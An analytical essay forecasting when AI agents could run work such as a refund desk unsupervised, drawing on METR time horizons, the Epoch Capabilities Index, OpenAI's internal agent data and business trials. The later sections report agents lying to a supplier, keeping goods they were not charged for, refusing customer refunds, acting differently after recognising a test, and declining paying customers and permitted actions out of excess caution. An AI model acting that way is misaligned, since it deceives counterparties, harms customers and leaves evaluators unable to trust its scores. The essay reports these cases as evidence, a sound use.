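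An ECI point has no meaning outside the index, so forecasting a time horizon in hours requires converting points to time. Using the same tasks and software, METR measured a time horizon of about 5 minutes for GPT-4o and 119 minutes for o3. The horizon doubled 4.6 times while ECI rose 22 points, or about 4.8 points per doubling. If ECI rises 14 points a year, horizons would double every 4.1 months, which is fairly close to METR's own doubling time.

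Despite the agreement, the ECI is weak evidence for a doubling time of 3.6 months. The same conversion turns Fable 5.2's score of 174 into a horizon of 73 hours, but the longest METR reported for any public model that month was 27 hours. If the model with the 27-hour horizon is near the top of the index, the conversion since o3 has been closer to 6.6 points per doubling, and the doubling time would be almost six months. The ECI is still good evidence that progress is faster than one doubling every seven months.

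A single index can also hide differences that matter to a firm. Epoch publishes separate scores for mathematics and software, but none for bookkeeping. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. That three-point gap in software equals two to three months of progress at the average rate, and the gap between mathematics and office work could easily be larger.

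### Straight, accelerating or flattening

A straight line on a chart of the logarithm of the horizon means that each doubling takes as long as the last. METR found that such a line fit data up to March 2025 much better than either growth by the same number of minutes each year or hyperbolic growth, which speeds up until it reaches infinity on a definite date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve for the horizon over time, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and the early part of such a curve contains almost no information about where it will level off. Small changes in the data could move the estimated ceiling from days to centuries.

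That test doesn't rule out a change in the trend since 2025. The main argument for acceleration is that AI now helps improve AI. METR's study of Anthropic estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. If better models keep shortening the time to the next model, each doubling will take less time than the one before.

In late 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist read the same data differently in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread started in 2024. In this reading, the ECI of the best available model began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024 only because OpenAI's progress sped up. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount about a year later, and the two companies have taken turns in the lead. Neither company has sped up twice, which would have made its progress four times as fast as at the start.

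On nostalgebraist's reading, each company got a single boost from large-scale reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks), and Anthropic got it later. The forecast would then be a straight line at the newer, steeper slope. The trend could also flatten, since a company can increase its spending on this kind of training tenfold much more easily from a small base than from a large one. The evidence comes from two companies and a noisy index, so this explanation is far from established. Still, it fits the data at least as well as continuous acceleration and needs fewer assumptions.

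Acceleration may also be confined to some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speedup on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in those fields, which makes it easier for companies to train models on them. The paper found no speedup on WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning problems in which models had no outside tools, but that test had only about a year of earlier data, so a speedup could have gone undetected. Someone forecasting customer support has little reason to assume the faster rate, so it makes sense to run the calculation with both the faster and slower rates.

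### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The sharpest recent break in trend is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of this loss on part of the company's own code and proposed it as a common measure of progress. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47%.

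In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR staff Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. If the new rate continues, a forecast made in January 2026 from the old trend would be more than two years too late.

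How far to extend the new line depends on what caused the break. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. In that case, the loss would fall quickly while the company caught up, and then the decline would slow again. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce many new pretraining methods as soon as 2027, which would keep the loss falling fast. Thirteen models from one company aren't enough evidence to tell whether the fast decline will continue.

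Part of the break may also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but mentions that Ord suspects it, that there is little test data, and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for them, the change would have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the old trend look too flat.

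A more basic problem for forecasting working agents is that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also publishes Anthropic's own curve. Loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz points out, yet METR's horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 to more than three hours for GPT-5. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but were 22 points apart on the ECI. A forecaster who relied on loss would therefore have missed most of the progress from 2023 to 2025.

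The opposite seems to have happened in 2026, when loss broke from its trend but the capability indexes didn't. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have suggested that the mismatch could arise because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. METR presents this as a hypothesis and has reviewed it less than its usual reports.

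One ability did jump at about the right time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task a model can do without writing out any reasoning, which probably depends more on pretraining than an agent's work does. The researchers had earlier fitted a trend to data from 2019 to April 2026. Their median forecast was that this horizon would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and they estimate its horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. Although the trend was fitted to seven years of data, the forecast was more than three years too slow within five months of the last data point.

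### From 27 hours to a working month

Kwa and colleagues count a working month as 167 hours. Reaching that from a 27-hour horizon takes log₂(167/27) = 2.63 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach a month in September 2027, about 9.5 months after November 2026. At seven months per doubling, it would take about 18 months, until mid-2028. In their original paper, they extrapolated to a month-long horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031, so even a return to the old pace of seven months per doubling would now reach it at the early end of that range.

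If all of METR's horizons are off by a factor of 2.3, which ErnestScribbler found possible, the starting point moves by 1.2 doublings, which at the faster rate moves the date by about four months in either direction. This shift is the same however far away the forecast date is, whereas the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with distance.

These dates assume a 50% success rate, which is too low for unsupervised work. Under the half-life model, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, or 6.1 doublings behind it. Requiring 99% success therefore adds about 22 months at the faster rate, which puts month-long tasks in mid-2029.

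The table gives the number of months from November 2026 under different assumptions. Each row assumes a doubling time of 3.6 months, a straight trend and the half-life model unless otherwise noted.

| Assumption | 167-hour task at 50% | 167-hour task at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 9.5 | 31 |
| Horizons really 2.3 times longer | 5 | 27 |
| Horizons really 2.3 times shorter | 14 | 36 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 9 | 22 |
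| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 10 | 47 |
| Doubling time of 7 months | 18 | 61 |
| Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 instead of the half-life model | 9.5 | 46 |

The forecast date for a month-long software task depends most on the doubling time. Changing it from 3.6 to seven months moves the date for a 99% success rate by two and a half years, from mid-2029 to the end of 2031. The choice between a straight and a bending trend hardly affects the date for 50% success, because fewer than three doublings remain, but it can move the 99% date by up to two years. A forecaster with limited time should therefore focus on the recent rate of progress and on how success falls with task length, and accept METR's figure of 27 hours as it stands.

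The refund desk is a harder case for this method. If refunds behaved like METR's software tasks, an agent could work without review once its 50% horizon reached 11 hours under the half-life model, 32 hours under METR's curve or 180 hours under the Weibull curve. Starting from a 27-hour horizon, agents would have passed the first threshold already, and would reach the second within a month and the third in about ten months. Yet when Li and colleagues tested models on business workflows this year, the best result in any one kind of business was 82%. No plausible doubling time explains the gap between that result and these forecasts. The forecasts depend most on the assumption that a ten-minute refund is as easy for an agent as a ten-minute software task, which METR's trend cannot be used to test.

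## Correcting for the difference between benchmark tasks and real work

METR calls its benchmark tasks much "cleaner" than real work. A ten-minute task in its set comes with full instructions and all the necessary files, involves no other people, and ends with a program marking the result. METR writes its tasks this way to be fair to people and agents who have never seen the project. A ten-minute refund at a real firm can start with a customer who gives the wrong order number. The firm makes unwritten exceptions for long-standing customers, the warehouse has to confirm that the parcel came back, and weeks may pass before anyone learns whether the payment was right.

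Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and let the agent work alone, so it doesn't have to work out what the customer wants or wait for the warehouse. Automatic scoring also makes benchmarks easier because, as Naam points out, it biases them toward clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark. Those tasks are also the easiest to train on, so benchmarks are full of the kind of work that models have practiced most.

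An agent starts each day without an experienced employee's context unless somebody gives it good notes. METR bases its task lengths on how long the tasks take people who also lack that context, so a refund that takes an experienced clerk ten minutes might count as an hour-long task on its scale.

### Messier tasks and human judges

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much the difference between benchmark tasks and real work matters. They scored each of their longer tasks by how many of 16 "messy" properties it had, such as mistakes that can't be undone or information the agent has to find. The average task scored about three and none scored above eight, whereas writing a good research paper would score at least nine. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than would be expected from task length alone.

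Agents improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half. If that holds for real work, messiness delays the forecast date by a fixed amount, and a forecaster can correct for it. However, the evidence covers only mildly messy tasks and models released up to early 2025.

An agent's success rate on the same task can depend on how its work is scored. In a follow-up study in 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real jobs from open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but when people reviewed a sample of the work, they found none of it ready to use because it lacked documentation or tests or was badly written. Even the code that passed needed another 20 to 30 minutes of a developer's time on average, about a third of what the whole job would have taken. The agent was useful with review but far from ready to work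 without it. Newer models write much better code, but a forecaster should still check whether a published success rate is based on automated tests or on the judgment of people who would have to use the work.

### Tasks that need judgment

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks with no answer key. On coding and optimization, models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested. They were also improving on work that is hard to score, but Newsroom America reports that they still failed to design a useful AI evaluation and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

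A score of zero useful designs could hide a good deal of progress, as scoring only whole answers did in arithmetic. A forecaster would learn more from how much work METR's staff needed to get each design ready to run.

In a predeployment evaluation, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it sometimes misread nuanced instructions. On a separate, open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

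Some refund tasks, such as calculating the amount and finding the account, are easy to check, and a company could train a model on millions of examples. Deciding whether to believe a customer who says the box arrived empty requires judgment, and the company may never find out whether it was empty. It would make sense to forecast these separately, with a later date for the disputed cases.

### OpenAI's records of its own agents

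The best data on agents doing real work comes from the companies that build them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) examined tasks that the company's researchers handed to coding agents. OpenAI randomly sampled 2% of conversations from January to July, according to a comment in the LessWrong thread about it. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded.

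Success rates generally rose over those months, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Because this definition includes supervision, the announcement is consistent with the intervention figure, and a forecast of unsupervised work can't count the intern as a milestone reached.

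In November, OpenAI published a follow-up, again called *Research acceleration* but subtitled *The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished a task without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

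The success rates are low for a company with some of the best agents in the world, but they are rising fast. The log-odds of success rose by 1.0 in seven months on the shorter tasks and by 1.3 on the longer ones, or about 1.8 and 2.2 a year. The fastest curve for the refund agent, based on METR's slope and a doubling time of 3.6 months, rose by 2.0 a year. So on tasks of a fixed length, agents at OpenAI seem to be improving about as quickly as METR's benchmark would suggest, though they started from a much lower level.

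Success rates differ widely between kinds of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, and 25% of the time at writing code for running and serving models. That gap of 2.4 in log-odds is more than a year of progress even at the fast rate. Some of it may come from task length, because checking on a training run can be a short job. Even so, when two kinds of technical work in one research department differ this much, the department's average is a poor guide to how well agents would handle a refund desk in another industry.

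### How the choice of tasks can bend the trend

Researchers decide what to give the agents, so the records describe delegated tasks rather than all tasks. The Rundown AI's headline, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), omits the word "delegated", though the article's summary includes it. The omission matters because high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents produced in the September report, so the success rates give almost no evidence of whether agents could do such planning.

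Changes in which tasks people delegate can also create or hide a trend in an agent's success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If researchers give it equal numbers of each, it succeeds 35% of the time. Once they learn what it is good at and make 80% of the tasks easy, it succeeds 50% of the time, although it hasn't changed.

Now suppose a better agent gets 80% of easy tasks right and 30% of hard ones. The researchers trust it more, so they reverse the mix and give it hard tasks four-fifths of the time. Measured success falls from 50% to 40%, even though the new agent is 20 points better at both kinds of task.

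OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assigned. The September report says they were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time, which would make the measured trend too slow. Sorting tasks by length removes only some of this effect, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September, and the type of work probably changed with an increase that large.

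The September report left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and the other 30 are unclear, the reported success rate is 57%, but the real one could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The unclear tasks are probably the ones that are hard to check, and agents tend to do worse on those, so the true rate is more likely to be below 57% than above it. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the September and November figures don't form a single trend.

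A refund desk can avoid most of these problems by giving the agent a random sample of all requests, including the ones staff would rather handle themselves, and having a person decide the uncertain outcomes.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam used the internal data to criticize benchmark forecasts. Naam converted a model's ECI score into a METR-style time horizon at 80% success and compared that with the length of task at which agents inside OpenAI succeeded 80% of the time. The converted horizon was 33 times as long. Google has started to publish similar data in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, and there the ratio was 41.

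Naam also compared the internal figures with the best model on the index on September 1, whose converted horizon was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Such short horizons are consistent with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, making the 80% horizon much shorter than the 50% horizon. A straight line through OpenAI's two October success rates, with log-odds plotted against the logarithm of task length, reaches 50% at 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes.

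One of three objections Naam responds to in an addendum is that the ECI might be the wrong measure. This does affect the larger ratios, because converting ECI points to hours overestimates the newest models' horizons. METR's longest measured 50% horizon, 27 hours, corresponds to an 80% horizon of 5.4 hours on METR's curve, or 8.7 hours under the half-life model. Dividing these by 12 minutes gives a 27- to 43-fold gap, so METR's own measurements are consistent with the 33-fold ratio but not the 133-fold one.

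Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that published data. Anthropic has released much less, so nobody outside can rule this out. Its agents may well do better than OpenAI's at real work, but it is hard to believe that they do 33 times better. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or at least 24 points on the ECI, and by November the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level on that index.

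The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. People have finished almost all of METR's tasks, but researchers ask agents to fix bugs that turn out to be in someone else's system, or to get an experiment to work when the idea behind it is wrong. If 15% of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve, the task length at 94% success is a fifth of the length at 80%, so the impossible tasks alone would produce a fivefold gap. If 20% were impossible, no agent could reach 80% on tasks of any length.

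Impossible tasks would also make the gap seem to grow. The slow growth that Naam finds in OpenAI's 80% horizon also appears in the success rates for March and October. Lines through each month's two rates put the 80% horizon at 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, a doubling every 19 months. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, excluding them would change those horizons to 17 and 33 minutes, a doubling in about seven months. Both calculations extend the lines well below two hours, so neither result is precise, but they show how much the growth of the gap depends on the share of impossible tasks, which nobody has measured.

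OpenAI's and METR's task times may also not be comparable. OpenAI's classifier estimates the time "a human" would take. If that means an OpenAI researcher, the same task would be assigned fewer hours than under METR's measure, which is based on newcomers. If the difference were as large as the 5- to 18-fold one between METR's contractors and its own staff, the 33-fold gap would shrink to between two- and sevenfold.

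The gap is still real for a business, which measures work in its own employees' hours. But a forecaster should correct for context only once. Anyone who has already multiplied the clerk's ten minutes by six, to get the hour a newcomer would need, shouldn't then divide the agent's horizon by the full 33.

### What the gap does to a date

A 33-fold gap takes log₂(33) = 5.04 doublings to close. That delays a threshold by 18 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and by almost three years if each takes seven months. The delay is the same for every threshold as long as the gap stays constant.

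If real-work horizons grow more slowly than benchmark horizons, the delay between them lengthens over time, so no fixed delay is right. The table applies both cases to the refund agent, using the 50% horizons it would need under each curve to get 98.96% of ten-minute refunds right. The uncorrected forecasts start from METR's 27-hour horizon in November 2026, and the corrected ones start from a thirty-third of that, or 49 minutes.

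| Curve | Horizon needed | Uncorrected | Constant gap | Real-work horizon doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | 11 hours | Already passed | Early 2028 | Early 2029 |
| METR's curve | 32 hours | December 2026 | Mid-2028 | Late 2029 |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 180 hours | September 2027 | Early 2029 | Mid-2031 |

If the gap grows, the delay is 31 months in the top row, 36 in the middle row and 45 in the bottom row. A slower real-world trend causes a longer delay for thresholds that are further away on the benchmark trend.

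A rough check suggests that Naam's correction of 33 is reasonable for this kind of work. On METR's curve, an agent with a 27-hour horizon should get 98.8% of ten-minute tasks right. The best score that Li and colleagues found on their simulated retail workflows was 82%. If those workflows take a person ten minutes, the curve predicts that score for a horizon of 58 minutes, a gap of about 28-fold. The closeness to Naam's figure is partly luck, because the gap is inversely proportional to the assumed length of the task. It would be 94-fold for a three-minute workflow and ninefold for a half-hour one. Kimi-K3, which scored the 82%, also probably has a horizon well under 27 hours, which would make the true gap smaller.

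The constant gap seems a better starting assumption than the growing one. Agents improved on METR's messier tasks about as fast as on the cleaner ones, and success on OpenAI's multi-hour tasks rose at about the benchmark's pace. The evidence for a growing gap comes mostly from a few months of data on the 80% horizon, where a small share of impossible tasks has a large effect. But unsupervised work requires far more than 80% success, and whatever limits the 80% horizon may matter even more at 99%. A forecaster could reasonably put the most likely date in 2028 and give a one-in-three chance to 2030 or later.

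### Tests built from paid work

A forecaster can also skip the conversion and look at tests that use professional work. Three well-known ones give very different impressions, largely because their definitions of success differ.

OpenAI's *GDPval* covers 44 occupations, with tasks that take an experienced professional about seven hours on average. An expert in the field compares the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of these comparisons, up from 39% for GPT-5 a few months earlier. The model gets a written brief with the relevant files and has one attempt, so the tasks don't require it to clarify a request with a client.

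When an expert compares a model's work with a professional's, the preferred work may still be unfit to use, because both could contain a mistake the expert didn't notice.

AI scored much lower on the Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, than on *GDPval*. The index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already done for pay, such as product videos, architectural drawings and small games, and that took them about 29 hours on average. People compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Many failures were basic, such as corrupted or missing files. A result from 2025 doesn't show what agents can do now, and projects such as 3D animation are unlike the work of a typical support desk. The low score is still a reason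 for caution when using *GDPval* to predict how well AI will do real work, because the two tests came out within weeks of each other and covered some of the same models.

The most recent results are from Epoch AI, which tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong reports that people graded the output by hand against the standard Epoch expects of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, but no model fully met the standard on any task. Two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would.

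| Source of the work | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | An expert rates the work at least as good as a professional's | 71% (GPT-5.2, December 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | A reasonable client would accept the files | 2.5% (best agent, October 2025) |
| Epoch AI's staff, in Hong | The work meets the standard for an employee | No task (six models, November 2026) |
| OpenAI's researchers, tasks of 2 to 4 hours | The agent finishes with no human intervention | 46% (October 2026) |

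Fable 5.2's average score of 82% in Epoch's results means that its work was typically most of the way to the standard, not that it did 82% of the tasks properly. The average is more useful to a forecaster than the number of tasks passed, which was zero, because the average can rise for some time before the first task passes. The two models were roughly tied on Epoch's own general index, the ECI, so the 17-point difference between them here also shows the limits of such an index.

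The kinds of mistakes models make matter for supervision. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings, much as Mythos 5 did in METR's test. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is a concern for firms that plan to replace a human reviewer with a second model, and for anyone who relies on success rates produced by an AI classifier, such as OpenAI's.

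Of the three tests, Epoch's is the most like a business function, because the work comes from one organization and the people who would have to use the results decide whether they are good enough. But each task ended when the model submitted its work. Monitoring training runs at OpenAI is the closest example to a business function in any of this data, because it continues for as long as the company trains models. Agents did it without help 79% of the time. In the other jobs, about one in five, people had to step in or the agent failed.

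## Comparing the forecast with trials of AI in business

In the corrected benchmark forecast, an agent runs the refund desk alone in about 2028. Companies have let agents run small businesses since early 2025, so a forecaster can already compare that date with some results. Nearly all of these businesses have lost money, but much of the trouble came from work that a refund desk doesn't involve, such as finding customers. The losses are therefore weaker evidence that 2028 is too early than they first seem.

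### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs started with a simulation, the first Vending-Bench, in which AI models managed a virtual vending machine. According to The Decoder's *As a virtual vending machine manager, AI swings from business smarts*, the models sometimes did better than people and sometimes spiraled into conspiracy theories. Andon concluded that the models lacked the long-term coherence a digital employee would need.

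In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds wholesalers online, orders stock by email and sets prices. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The table combines the benchmark's leaderboard with newer results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

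| Model family | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Grok | 4.3: $35; 4.5: $3,887; 4.6: $9,047; 4.7: $10,537 |
| GPT | 5.5: $7,524; 5.6 Sol: $9,619; 6 Astra: $15,515; 6 Sol: $14,428 |
| Claude Opus | 4.6: $8,018; 4.7: $10,937; 5: $11,182; 5.5: $9,235 |

Grok's score rose from almost nothing to about $9,000 in a few versions. This looks like an abrupt threshold, perhaps partly because the score measures profit, which is what remains after costs. An agent that buys a drink for $1.90 and sells it for $2 makes ten cents. If it bargains the supplier down by 10%, it makes 29 cents, so a modest improvement in bargaining nearly triples the profit. Tracking the prices each Grok model paid might have shown a much smoother improvement.

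The record score has risen roughly linearly, by about $822 a month. By mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon held the record with $16,484. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. If the trend continues, agents would match that in the summer of 2031. But the trend includes only record-setting models, so it leaves out every new model that scored lower than an older one, such as Opus 5.5.

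Claude Fable 5.2 is one of the two top models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, yet it came twelfth here, with $9,628. According to Andon's account, relayed by the Chinese AI outlet 新智元 in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the model recognized that it was in a test and recalled the paper describing how the simulation sets demand. It then suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon thinks this caution explains only part of the poor result. Still, a model that recognizes a test can score too low, as may have happened here, or too high if it remembers how the test works.

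Because the score is a bank balance, an agent can also raise it by cheating. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged about 79% of what it had really paid. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 both refused to refund customers, which saves money in the simulation but would fail the audit in the refund firm's claim. GPT-6 Astra never lied, as far as Andon Labs could find, and it earned more than any of them. A high score therefore didn't require dishonesty, and a firm can't tell from the balance alone whether an agent is honest.

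### Shops with real customers

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. Claude chose the products and set the prices. Andon's staff restocked the shop and, without telling Claude, also acted as its wholesaler.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, the agent agreed to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

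Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did better in its second phase. Newer Claude models ran it, they could always see what each item had cost, and they had to look up prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. This matters for forecasting because a firm can add procedures without waiting for a better model. But the customers, who were Anthropic's staff, had also grown tired of pressing the agent for deals, so the better results came from some mixture of better models, better tools and easier customers.

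Adding an AI manager helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the manager approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, and both apparently gave in too easily to persuasive customers.

The second phase also fell well short of unsupervised work. The agent was given no way to pay suppliers, so that a person would check each purchase. Staff also had to rescue it from bad deals, including a contract to fix the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters at the Wall Street Journal tried their own version of the shop and talked the agent into giving away its whole stock.

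Andon later placed more machines in the offices of AI companies. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven machines and more than $14,000 in total sales, or about $2,000 a machine before costs.

In April 2026, Andon began selling on the open market through a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. A Claude-based agent called Luna runs the San Francisco shop, which started with $100,000. An SFGate reporter, quoted by Slashdot, visited in September and found $60,000 left, an empty store and people approving every decision. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store." Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote.

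The café's agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. It arranged the electricity, the permits and the job advertisements. Then it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and a supply of canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu uses. An Andon employee told the Associated Press that the agent forgets old orders once they drop out of its context window, the text a model can take into account at one time (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

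By May the café had sold about $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left of its budget of more than $21,000. *The barista is human* (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) notes that much of the money went on one-time setup costs, so any new café could have had similar figures. The later figures are harder to attribute to opening a new café. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days in November, and on many days the agent's computing costs matched or exceeded the takings.

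The café runs with little supervision. A woman from Andon who lives nearby handles the register and technical problems but rarely comes by, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Andon can leave the agent alone because it is running an experiment and can afford mistakes such as the glove order. A low intervention rate is therefore weak evidence of ability unless someone also measures the results.

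Simulated profit has been a poor guide to real profit so far. In Vending-Bench, customers arrive without being attracted, in numbers that depend on the season, the weather and the price. The office shop had a similar advantage, since its customers worked in the building, and it eventually made money. The café and the San Francisco shop had to attract strangers and pay wages. Computing costs also differ. A simulated year cost $810 with GPT-6 Astra, about 5% of its final balance, whereas Mona's computing can cost more than a day's coffee sales. The simulation was a better guide to two other problems, weak bargaining and poor memory, which are more relevant to a refund desk.

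### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon's newest trial, Make Me a Million-Bench, had the least human involvement. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 per business. Under the rules Faisal describes, every business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, a website, email and the ability to start more agents. The agents had to deliver within 24 hours, give refunds easily and sell something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. They couldn't send unsolicited sales messages.

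All fifteen businesses had lost money after 77 hours. The table uses Andon Labs' results for each business and the revenue that Faisal reports. The figures exclude computing costs, which Andon didn't publish.

| Model | Average loss | Sales, all five businesses | Revenue, all five businesses | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | 11 | $698 | $342 |
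| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | 1 | $128 | $282 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by selling nothing, but an agent that left all $5,000 in the bank would have beaten it. Andon wrote that Astra had won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy." It limited advertising to $65 per business, refused to accept websites' terms of service on the businesses' behalf, and asked for human help 21 times even though the rules didn't allow any. It also interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers.

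Fable 5.2's results are more informative about how close agents are to running a business, because it made sales, mainly of energy-code reports for builders and printed programs for funerals. It turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same prices and spending, its revenue would have been about $1,640 instead of $698. It spent about $1,710, so by this rough calculation its five businesses together would have nearly broken even, losing around $70 before computing costs. Andon concludes that models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close.

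Andon has an interest in people believing its claim about "getting close", because the businesses ran on Pion, its platform for autonomous companies, which it began offering to outsiders in September. The reported losses are probably reliable, since they are unwelcome news for a company with such a product, but the "getting close" claim calls for more caution.

### Bottleneck Labs' two trials

The startup Bottleneck Labs ran the July and August trials, in which agents added five users to an app and were idle for most of a weekend's work. It promotes its experiments with headlines about lies and spam and invites readers to subscribe for the next one, so it benefits when agents misbehave in memorable ways. It also published full records of the August runs, so others can check its account of them.

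Much of the agent's trouble in July came from websites that block bots. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* reports that the agent couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt and ran into login errors with Apple's and Meta's advertising services. It then paid $99.50 for 50 app testers and structured the job to give them an incentive to buy the app. In the last 12 hours, it changed the price six times, eventually making the app free. It also didn't detect that the browser had used up the computer's memory, and it lost three hours to the resulting crash.

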